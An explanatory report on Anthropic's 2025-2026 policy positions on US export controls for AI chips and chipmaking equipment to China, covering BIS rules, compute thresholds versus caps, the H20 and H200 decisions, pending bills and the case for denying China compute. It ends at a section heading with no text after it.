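# Anthropic on chip export controls abroad and AI limits at home

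## Chips, export controls and compute caps: the basic terms

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, asked the US government for strict limits on the advanced chips that China can obtain. For AI developers at home, itself included, it asked for much lighter rules that would require them to disclose how they test their models and guard against dangers. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a comment on the White House's July 2025 AI programme, names both strict export controls and "AI development transparency standards" as crucial next steps in a single sentence. In 2026 the company proposed stricter domestic rules: mandatory testing, a government power to block or halt models, and a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors. To compare the foreign and domestic positions, readers need to know what each kind of rule counts and what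 happens to a company that exceeds the threshold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, were among the former OpenAI executives who founded the company in 2021. They gave it a mission centred on AI safety, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay hostile to US chip policy. Anthropic is a frontier developer: it trains models at or near the highest current capability, which takes enormous computing power, or compute. In a March submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would require linked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts of electricity. It asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year.

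Anthropic has a direct stake in both export controls and domestic AI limits. Export controls restrict the chips available to Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, while a limit on compute inside the United States would restrict Anthropic itself. Disclosure rules would also apply to Anthropic, but it could still train and release what it liked.

### Why compute is the lever

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and chips, and governments have concentrated on the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large training runs are detectable because they often take thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas a public algorithm is hard to withhold. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Several steps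 in the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography (which prints the finest circuit patterns), depend on very few firms. Nvidia, for instance, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan.

Cost also makes chips easier to control. Anthropic valued 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly $40 million, or about $23,500 each, in its chip policy statement *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). Few organisations can afford ten thousand of them, and purchases that large leave financial records.

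Export controls don't block all access to chips. Chips are small enough to smuggle, and Anthropic described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. It put some documented cases at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can also rent time on chips in someone else's data centre.

The four properties apply as much to a data centre in Texas as to one in China. The Cairo Review essay recounts that the idea of restricting compute began with researchers worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and that policymakers narrowed it to China from about 2022. Clark took part in the earlier phase by contributing to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that identified compute as a key factor. The essay calls the narrowing misguided, but a reader can accept its history without sharing that view.

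### How US chip controls work

An export control is a rule that forbids, or requires a license for, the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for export controls on AI chips. It gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and invite comments, so a new rule can take effect the day it is published.

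BIS lists the chips it controls, defining them by performance. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a restricted destination, or to a restricted buyer elsewhere, must apply for a licence. BIS and other agencies then review the application under a standard fixed in advance. A "presumption of denial" means they refuse the licence unless the applicant can show why they should grant it. In a "case-by-case review", they start without that presumption.

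The main performance measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. According to *BIS Reverses Course*, from the infrastructure vendor Introl, Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832.

Both review standards appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that eased sales of the H200 to China. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that don't meet both limits stay under the presumption of denial. The exporter of a qualifying chip must also certify, among other things, that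 American customers will face no delay, that an independent US laboratory will test the shipment, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the supplier's shipments to US customers.

US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips on 7 October 2022, and tightened those controls on 17 October 2023. It tightened them again in December 2024, for chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and limited the chips each could buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit the earlier limits. The administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May and had reversed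 the H20 ban by the time of the July Action Plan, according to Blockchain.News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster U.S. Leadership*. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. A BIS rule of 15 January 2026 put this decision into effect.

US approval to sell chips did not guarantee that they reached China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 272,000 older-generation processors to four Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent, according to licensing data described by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting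 cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, without saying why.

In the same month BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips. Under its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s or H200s. BIS had previously advised that providing computational capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a reversal of that policy and considers its legal basis uncertain, because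 BIS had earlier lobbied for a statute that would have given it the power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

### Thresholds and caps

Writers on AI policy often confuse compute thresholds with compute caps. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a company must meet certain requirements, such as reporting, testing or applying for a licence, to continue. A compute cap is an amount above which the activity is forbidden, regardless of the company's conduct. A foreign cap applies to other countries, and a domestic cap applies to developers at home.

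The Diffusion Rule contained both a "no-license compute threshold" and "foreign compute caps", as Anthropic called them in its April 2025 statement on the rule. The threshold was 1,700 H100s for buyers in the middle tier of countries. Smaller orders needed no government permission and did not count towards the country's total. The caps were the limits on those totals. Anthropic also praised the rule's "domestic compute requirements", meaning provisions to make companies build in the United States. These are close to the opposite of a domestic cap because they increase domestic compute.

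| Number | Rule | What happens above it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 H100s in one order | Diffusion Rule, middle tier | Government review | Threshold |
| A country's total allowance | Diffusion Rule, middle tier | No more chips, barring special arrangements | Cap |
| 10^26 operations in training | Diffusion Rule, model weights | Authorisation needed to export the weights to many countries | Threshold |
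| Half of US shipments of the same chip | January 2026 rule, China | Presumption of denial | Cap in effect |
| 12 million TPP of remote compute | November 2026 rule | Licence needed to supply the data centre | Threshold |

(A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work; whoever has them can run the model.)

Thresholds and caps are clearly distinct by definition, but less so in practice. A threshold that triggers a licence requirement works almost like a cap if the agency refuses nearly every licence. The 50% limit on H200s is unusual in another way, because the number of chips China may have rises with the number American customers buy. A proposed limit therefore includes both a number and the duty or prohibition that applies once that number is crossed.

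### Domestic measures in order of strictness

The same care applies to rules for developers at home, which differ in how much they leave to the company.

Disclosure rules, also called transparency rules, are the mildest. The developer must publish its safety procedures and test results and report incidents, but no official approves or forbids the model. Mandatory testing goes a step further by taking away the choice of whether to test. A bad result still carries no legal consequence of its own. (Anthropic's March 2025 submission accepted such a duty in principle, on condition that evidence of critical national-security risks appeared first.)

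Blocking power lets the government stop or reverse a model's release, or halt its training, after reviewing the particular case. A domestic cap is stricter still, because it applies before anyone knows what the model can do, and no test result can exempt a model from it. A waiting period restricts what a developer does with a finished model and does not fit neatly on this scale of strictness.

This order ranks measures by legal form, not by how much they restrict developers in practice. A cap set far above every planned training run would restrict nobody, while a suspicious official with blocking power could hold up every release. Still, the order gives a first idea of how Anthropic's 2025 positions on China and on American developers differed. For China, the company supported measures at the strict end, prohibitions and near-prohibitions on chip exports. For American developers, its main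 request was at the mild end. The comparison is rough because the US government cannot make a Chinese laboratory publish its safety tests. It can only withhold what American and allied firms sell, which does not limit the chips China makes for itself.

### From chips to FLOP

Export rules mostly count chips or their speed, while proposals about models usually count the arithmetic that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a simple formula connects the two:

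total FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the developer achieves 40% of that, the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At Anthropic's price per chip, the hardware would cost around $235 million.

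That run falls short of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights began, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The same cluster would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, or the developer could use some 32,000 chips for 90 days. The 750 chips of the November 2026 remote-access rule would take more than ten years.

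Total FLOP measures the size of a training run but doesn't capture everything that makes a chip useful. The H20 is the standard example. Anthropic conceded that it was worse than the H100 for initial training but argued that it excelled at generating text. That matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. A rule based only on arithmetic speed would understate the usefulness of such a chip. The January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

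The formula also shows why small orders are a concern. A single purchase of 1,700 H100s, the largest a middle-tier buyer could make without a licence, would take nearly five years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the same 40%. Nineteen such purchases pooled in one cluster would take 90 days.

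## What Anthropic has asked Washington to do about chips

Anthropic sent its first detailed list of chip requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 6 March 2025, when the office was collecting advice for the AI Action Plan. The list (Anthropic, 2025) covered one chip, one kind of agreement with foreign governments, one number in the Diffusion Rule and one agency's budget, and included a general request for export restrictions on "certain model weights". Nearly all of it concerned chips that physically cross a border. By the end of 2026, the company also wanted limits on chipmaking machines, on renting chips from abroad and on copying American models.

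### The March 2025 submission

The chip was Nvidia's H20, which the controls did not yet cover. Anthropic called this a loophole and asked the administration to close it.

The request depends on a difference between training a model and generating text with it. In the first stage of training, a chip processes large blocks of existing text at once, and its speed at arithmetic is usually the limit. When a model generates text, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. Suppose the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then read the weights 50 times a second, so a single answer grows by at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. The chip can work on many answers with each read, which raises the total output but not the speed of any one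 answer. The H20 had slow arithmetic and fast memory.

Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a lot of text, because it writes many attempts at a problem before each adjustment of its weights, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words per attempt. A laboratory could therefore do much of this later training on chips that are poor at initial training. Clark (2025) cited an estimate by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to a House committee that September. The group estimated that the H20 was about 20% better than the H100 at running models and had about twice the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

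Anthropic asked that the government of any country at high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the United States before the country could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Under the agreement, the country would align its export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. At the H100 price Anthropic cites, 50,000 chips cost about $1.2 billion.

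The company also wanted the government to lower the Diffusion Rule's no-licence threshold of 1,700 H100s, because a buyer could acquire many chips through repeated small orders. One order of 1,700 chips costs about $40 million, so thirty orders would bring in 51,000 chips for $1.2 billion. That is more than enough for a 50,000-chip site, for which Anthropic wanted an agreement between governments, but no official would have reviewed any of the orders and none would have counted towards the country's total.

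A smuggler would still have to disguise thirty purchases as unrelated and then gather the chips somewhere with enough electricity. Anthropic thought smugglers could disguise the purchases, because Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in third countries. In his written answers, Clark described a Singapore case as a scheme to move servers to DeepSeek. The case was worth $390 million, roughly the value of ten orders at the threshold.

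Lowering the threshold makes this kind of splitting harder. At 500 chips, the same buyer would need about a hundred orders. But legitimate customers who wanted 600 or 1,000 chips would also face a review. Anthropic acknowledged this drawback and did not propose a figure. It suggested that the four members of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that decides which foreign buyers to restrict, should choose one.

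More reviews mean more work for BIS, and Anthropic asked for more funding for the bureau's enforcement. This was the least controversial of its requests. By September the House Appropriations Committee had proposed $303 million for BIS, matching the President's request, and Clark welcomed the figure.

The request on model weights was much less specific. Anthropic didn't say which weights the government should control or how large a training run should be before controls apply, although the Diffusion Rule had already specified both. Anthropic explained its reasoning more clearly in the submission's passage on the security of AI laboratories. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets what the restricted chips were used to make without having to train on them, and Anthropic thought one such theft could seriously harm the whole system of export controls. It asked for federal standards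 for the physical and computer security of training clusters, and for technical standards to keep weights encrypted even while a model is running.

### The Diffusion Rule comment of April 2025

Eight weeks later Anthropic submitted a comment supporting the basic structure of the Diffusion Rule, which placed few restrictions on close allies, some limits on most other countries and strict controls on adversaries. It also warned against postponing the 15 May start date, arguing that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips and that a delay would give them more time to do so.

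Anthropic's clearest endorsement of a compute cap is in its public statement on the comment. There it says that the rule's "foreign compute caps", together with its domestic requirements, ensure that American firms build the coming AI infrastructure in America. A middle-tier country that wanted more computing power than its allowance would have a reason to invest in data centres in the United States. Anthropic compared the alternative to the move of solar panel and battery manufacturing overseas.

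These caps applied to most countries, including many that the United States does not regard as adversaries. Anthropic supported them partly because it feared smuggling, since chips sold to a third country can end up in China. The company also wanted the largest training sites to be in the United States, and it was willing to ration chips to friendly and neutral countries for that purpose.

Anthropic did, however, want some countries to have more chips. In its April comment, it repeated its March requests for a lower threshold and more enforcement money, and also asked that middle-tier countries with secure data centres be allowed to buy additional chips under agreements between governments. In March, it had presented such agreements as a condition for high-risk countries to host a large site, but it now presented them as a way for well-protected countries to exceed their limits. Under both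 versions, countries would get chips in exchange for cooperating against smuggling, but the April version would have loosened the rule for the well-protected countries.

None of these changes took effect, because the administration withdrew the rule the following month.

### From the H20 to the H200

Anthropic briefly got the H20 ban it wanted in April 2025, about a month after its submission, though the timing alone does not show that Anthropic influenced the decision. The administration later reversed the ban. Anthropic objected in its July comment on the Action Plan, urging the administration to keep the control and pointing out that the plan itself called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei was struggling to produce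 its chips in volume. Clark added in September that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

Anthropic then opposed selling a stronger chip to China. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified before a Senate foreign relations subcommittee. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) praised the administration for refusing to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. He asked it to refuse "H200-class chips" from any manufacturer too, because they came close to Blackwell in performance. Six days later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

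According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), the BIS rule that followed in January 2026 reflected greater concern for American companies' costs and competitiveness. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than seventeen times the number at the 50,000-chip site in Anthropic's original submission. None had shipped by then.

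In March 2025, Anthropic asked for a tighter rule than the one in force, and by December it was trying to prevent a looser one. Its principle had not changed, but it was now defending a limit on much more powerful chips.

### Equipment, remote access and distillation

The most detailed new requests in Chhabra's testimony concerned semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines that make chips. Anthropic had listed "semiconductor tooling" among the useful export controls in March but had made no specific requests about it. Chhabra wanted allied governments to match American restrictions, with wider bans covering China as a whole and all its advanced chip factories and toolmakers. He also wanted to stop allied companies from supplying components and servicing to those factories, since machines already in China are of limited use without maintenance. Finally, he asked for a rule barring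 American chip factories from using Chinese tools, because using them would give the toolmakers information and customers.

In another new request, Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad and from using American models over the internet. In September 2025, Anthropic had already barred companies anywhere in the world from using its own models if they were majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no other frontier developer had gone so far, and he asked the government to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the AI sector. This would have put Anthropic's competitors under much the same limits it had chosen for itself.

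The testimony mentioned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as a problem but proposed no specific remedy for it. Five months later, it was one of the company's main policy subjects. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published on 14 May about competition with China, describes Chinese laboratories that open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them. Anthropic asked for a law that clearly makes these "distillation attacks" illegal, and for help sharing intelligence about them among American laboratories and with the government. By then, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

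Two of the paper's three policy requests are for the government to act against distillation and to close the loopholes in chip controls, namely smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the equipment rules. The paper cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, a route that US controls did not yet cover. It says tighter controls and larger enforcement budgets would "lower China's compute ceiling", and that this would also hinder distillation, which needs a certain amount of compute.

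Anthropic also asked the administration in the May paper to promote exports of American AI hardware and models. This differs from its 2025 comment, which supported caps on chip exports to most countries, partly to keep data centres in America. The two positions can be reconciled if American companies run the foreign data centres and keep Chinese customers out of them. Chhabra's testimony suggests something like that, since he wanted the world to adopt American models running on American chips in "American data centers". Even so, rationing chips to third countries conflicts with encouraging them to buy, and the May paper does not ask for country caps.

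Anthropic's support for restrictions on Chinese AI also led to a dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* that on 27 July 2026 Amodei rejected accusations that his company had lobbied to ban them. Anthropic had requested controls on the export of secret weights in March 2025, but that is a different measure from a ban on publishing weights. Clark's written answers support the denial for 2025. When a member of Congress asked whether open models might need guardrails or licensing, he recommended that the government build up its ability to test both open and proprietary models, and didn't propose a licence.

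In September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council, a major Washington trade association, over chip policy.

Amodei restated the requests on 30 November 2026 in an essay mostly about rules for American developers. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, he asked the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centres. He also asked for protection for model weights and confidential algorithms, and for stricter measures against distillation.

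| Subject | Anthropic's position in 2025 | Anthropic's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Control the H20; from December, refuse H200-class chips | Block chip shipments |
| Smuggling | Lower the 1,700-chip threshold; sign agreements with high-risk countries; fund BIS | Tighten controls and enlarge enforcement budgets |
| Third countries | Keep the caps, with more chips for secure partners | Promote exports of American AI |
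| Model weights | Restrict exports of certain weights | Protect weights and secret algorithms |
| Chipmaking equipment | General support in March; detailed requests in December | Close remaining gaps |
| Remote access | Close it (first requested in December) | Close it |
| Distillation | A problem, with no separate remedy | Make it illegal; share intelligence on attacks |

Throughout the period, Anthropic asked Washington to deny China strong chips and to enforce the controls better. It consistently raised concerns about model weights too, though it was never very specific about which ones. Its later requests address ways China can gain computing power or capable models without buying chips. China can make its own chips, rent them abroad, or train its models on the answers of American ones. The government partly met the request on renting with the BIS rule of November 2026.

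### The three bills of November 2026

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), recalls a plan he had published earlier that autumn to negotiate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the November essay supported three bills on chip technology: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, also backed them.

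To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers keep track of where their advanced AI chips are and tell the government about any that seem to have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A threshold lower than 1,700 chips would have made officials examine more orders before the sale, whereas tracking follows the chips afterwards. In the example of the thirty split orders, each purchase could look innocent, but tracking would show 51,000 chips at the same site. Tracking works only if it is hard to disable or spoof. Nvidia has announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location technology, which would partly anticipate the bill.

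The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, is close to what Chhabra requested. It would press allies to restrict both the sale of advanced equipment to China and its maintenance there. The most important suppliers outside the United States include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill is meant to slow China's efforts to make competing chips and would not directly limit Nvidia's sales. Its success would depend heavily on whether allied governments cooperate. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists uneven implementation among allies as a weakness of existing controls, along with smuggling and the cost to American firms.

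The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to which chips can be exported. The Commerce Department can now allow or block chip exports without consulting Congress, which is how the administration was able to permit exports of the H20 and then the H200. Lawfare compares the proposed oversight to the procedure for arms sales, in which the executive notifies Congress of a major sale and Congress has a fixed period to pass a resolution against it. The President can veto that resolution, so Congress rarely stops a determined administration in arms sales, but the notice makes a sale public and lets opponents contest it before it happens. The bill has supporters in both parties, including a Republican committee chairman, but the White House's AI adviser criticised it.

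Lawmakers have since added a direct ban to the bill, but accounts of it differ. The Business Times describes an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe an updated text that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. An 18-month ban that began with the defence bill's passage in December 2026 would expire around mid-2028, the year by which Anthropic, in its May paper, expects AI with transformative effects to have arrived. A ban on only Blackwell chips would not cover the H200, and would mainly write into law a refusal to sell Blackwells that Chhabra had already credited to the administration a year earlier.

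Amodei wants to end remote access, but the three bills he endorsed do not include the Remote Access Security Act, which was written for that purpose. The Act would settle the legal doubt about the November rule by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing power. The permanent version of AI OVERWATCH would ban some remote access directly, but if the 18-month version passes without such a clause, the restriction will still rest on the disputed rule.

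None of the three bills had become law by 1 December 2026. Lawmakers were negotiating over whether to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence bill, which has to pass before the end of the year. Lau and colleagues report that negotiators were circulating revised language from all three and from a fourth, the BLADE Act. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported including chip restrictions in the final version. Reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy had added to the momentum. Huang was due to testify before House and Senate panels in early December. Nvidia had long resisted tighter controls but signalled that it might accept some limits. It had less to lose than before, because in August it had put its revenue from chip sales to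 Chinese data centres at close to zero.

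## The argument for keeping advanced chips from China

Anthropic's requests for chip export controls depend on five claims. The main defenses of these claims are Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and the company's May 2026 paper on competition with China.

1. Computing power largely decides how capable a country's AI models are.
2. Export controls substantially reduce the computing power that Chinese developers can use.
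3. China cannot soon make up the shortfall with chips of its own.
4. It would be gravely dangerous for an authoritarian government to lead in AI.
5. A large American lead makes caution and negotiation easier.

The case for denying China advanced chips requires claims 1 to 3 to all be true. At least one of claims 4 and 5 must be true as well, because they supply the reason for the policy. Production figures and model tests bear directly on claims 1 to 3. Claims 4 and 5 are forecasts of how governments and companies will behave, and there is less evidence for them.

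### Amodei's answer to DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems in writing before it answers, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $6 million. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the releases made chip controls more important, although the controls looked pointless if Chinese engineers could come close to American models so cheaply.

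He began with scaling laws, which describe how models steadily improve as developers train them with more compute. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Meanwhile the cost of any given result keeps falling. An idea that doubles efficiency, which Amodei calls a 2x "compute multiplier", cuts the cost of the 40% result from $10 million to $5 million. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone raised efficiency by a factor of 1.68 a year. For early 2025, he guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, including better hardware and engineering.

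Developers also occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up, as they did in 2024 with reinforcement learning on written chains of reasoning. Companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and several of them could briefly produce similar reasoning models. Amodei expected this period to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage.

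He then compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier and was still ahead on many tests. A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost of matching Sonnet about fourfold. V3 was also weaker, by roughly a factor of two in compute, so a developer on the trend should have paid about one-eighth of Sonnet's cost. If Sonnet cost $40 million, one-eighth is $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. On these figures DeepSeek was at best on the trend, but the first company to reach that point was Chinese, which was new. The $6 million also left out research and failed attempts. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion.

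Amodei argues that cheaper training makes chips more valuable because developers spend the savings on better models. Suppose American developers have 100,000 chips and Chinese developers have 10,000, and both learn a trick that doubles efficiency. They can now do what 200,000 and 20,000 chips did before. The ratio is still ten to one, or 20 points on his illustrative scale, but each extra chip that reaches China does twice as much useful work.

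The same example shows a limit to the argument. The Chinese developers remain behind, but they can now build a model they couldn't build before. If the worry is a particular dangerous capability, controls only delay China's access to it.

Amodei thought delaying China's access to chips could be enough. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He predicted a bipolar world if China had millions of chips by then, but if it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, but offered the possible reply that it would probably lack the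 chips to run them on a competitive scale.

### Chinese models near the frontier

The record of Chinese models since then is the strongest evidence against the claim that compute decides capability. A Lawfare essay calls the chip controls a cautionary tale because, after three years of tightening, the gap had narrowed, and DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM stood at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer rebutting Amodei agrees with him that DeepSeek's achievement was efficient engineering, not a scientific miracle, but rejects as outdated the idea that export controls can decide the outcome.

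The OpenRouter figures mostly measure popularity. Cheap open models can win a lot of traffic without being the best, and Anthropic says large companies adopt them less than closed frontier models. Estimates of the capability gap are more relevant. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that China is generally considered about seven months behind, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. In January 2025 Amodei had judged V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older. These estimates are too rough to show small changes, but they give no sign that the gap has grown.

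Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up through talent, evasion of the controls and distillation. It adds that better algorithms don't replace compute, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to them. This may well be right, but it makes it hard to test whether the controls work, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame loopholes if they keep up.

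Chinese developers' complaints are better evidence, since they have little reason to make American policy look effective. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Compute seems to matter a great deal for getting ahead but less for following a few months behind.

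### What the controls stop and what gets past them

The largest effect of the controls may be on chip factories. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have received at least one extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if governments had not blocked the sale, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. With more of these machines, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Nobody can verify this counterfactual, but it is consistent with SMIC's present difficulties.

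DeepSeek's chips are a useful test of the controls on finished chips. Its fleet was reportedly a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H100 had been banned since its release, the H800 was legal until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal when Amodei wrote. He concluded that any H100s must have been smuggled, but also that the controls were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. Nvidia answered the smuggling claims by saying that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also traces V3 and R1 to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules of the time. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek trained its published models on legal chips and owned some illegal ones. Nvidia's answer is harder to defend for DeepSeek's later models, since Anthropic cites US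 government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

Amodei defended the controls by arguing that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. The Supermicro prosecution alleges that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, which suggests that his $1 billion figure was too low. Still, at Anthropic's price for an H100, $2.5 billion would buy at most about 106,000 chips, whereas Amodei was worried about millions of chips.

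Officials also struggle to find out how much gets through. The controls assume that somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted companies off equivalent chips in the cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules themselves provide no way to do any of this. Renting chips in foreign data centres required no smuggling, because US controls did not cover it when Anthropic published its May 2026 paper.

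Distillation offers a way around chip controls. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how much the laboratories' models improved. Distilling still takes some compute, but if copying explains much of China's progress, chip controls alone will not produce a large lead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the controls also can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

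Licensed sales could exceed all known smuggling. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule on the H200 could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the cap at 890,000 chips, over eight times as many as the Supermicro money could have bought, and calculated that they would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. So the controls restrict China's compute only while Washington keeps them strict or Beijing turns the chips away, as it did with the H200.

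### Can China make its own?

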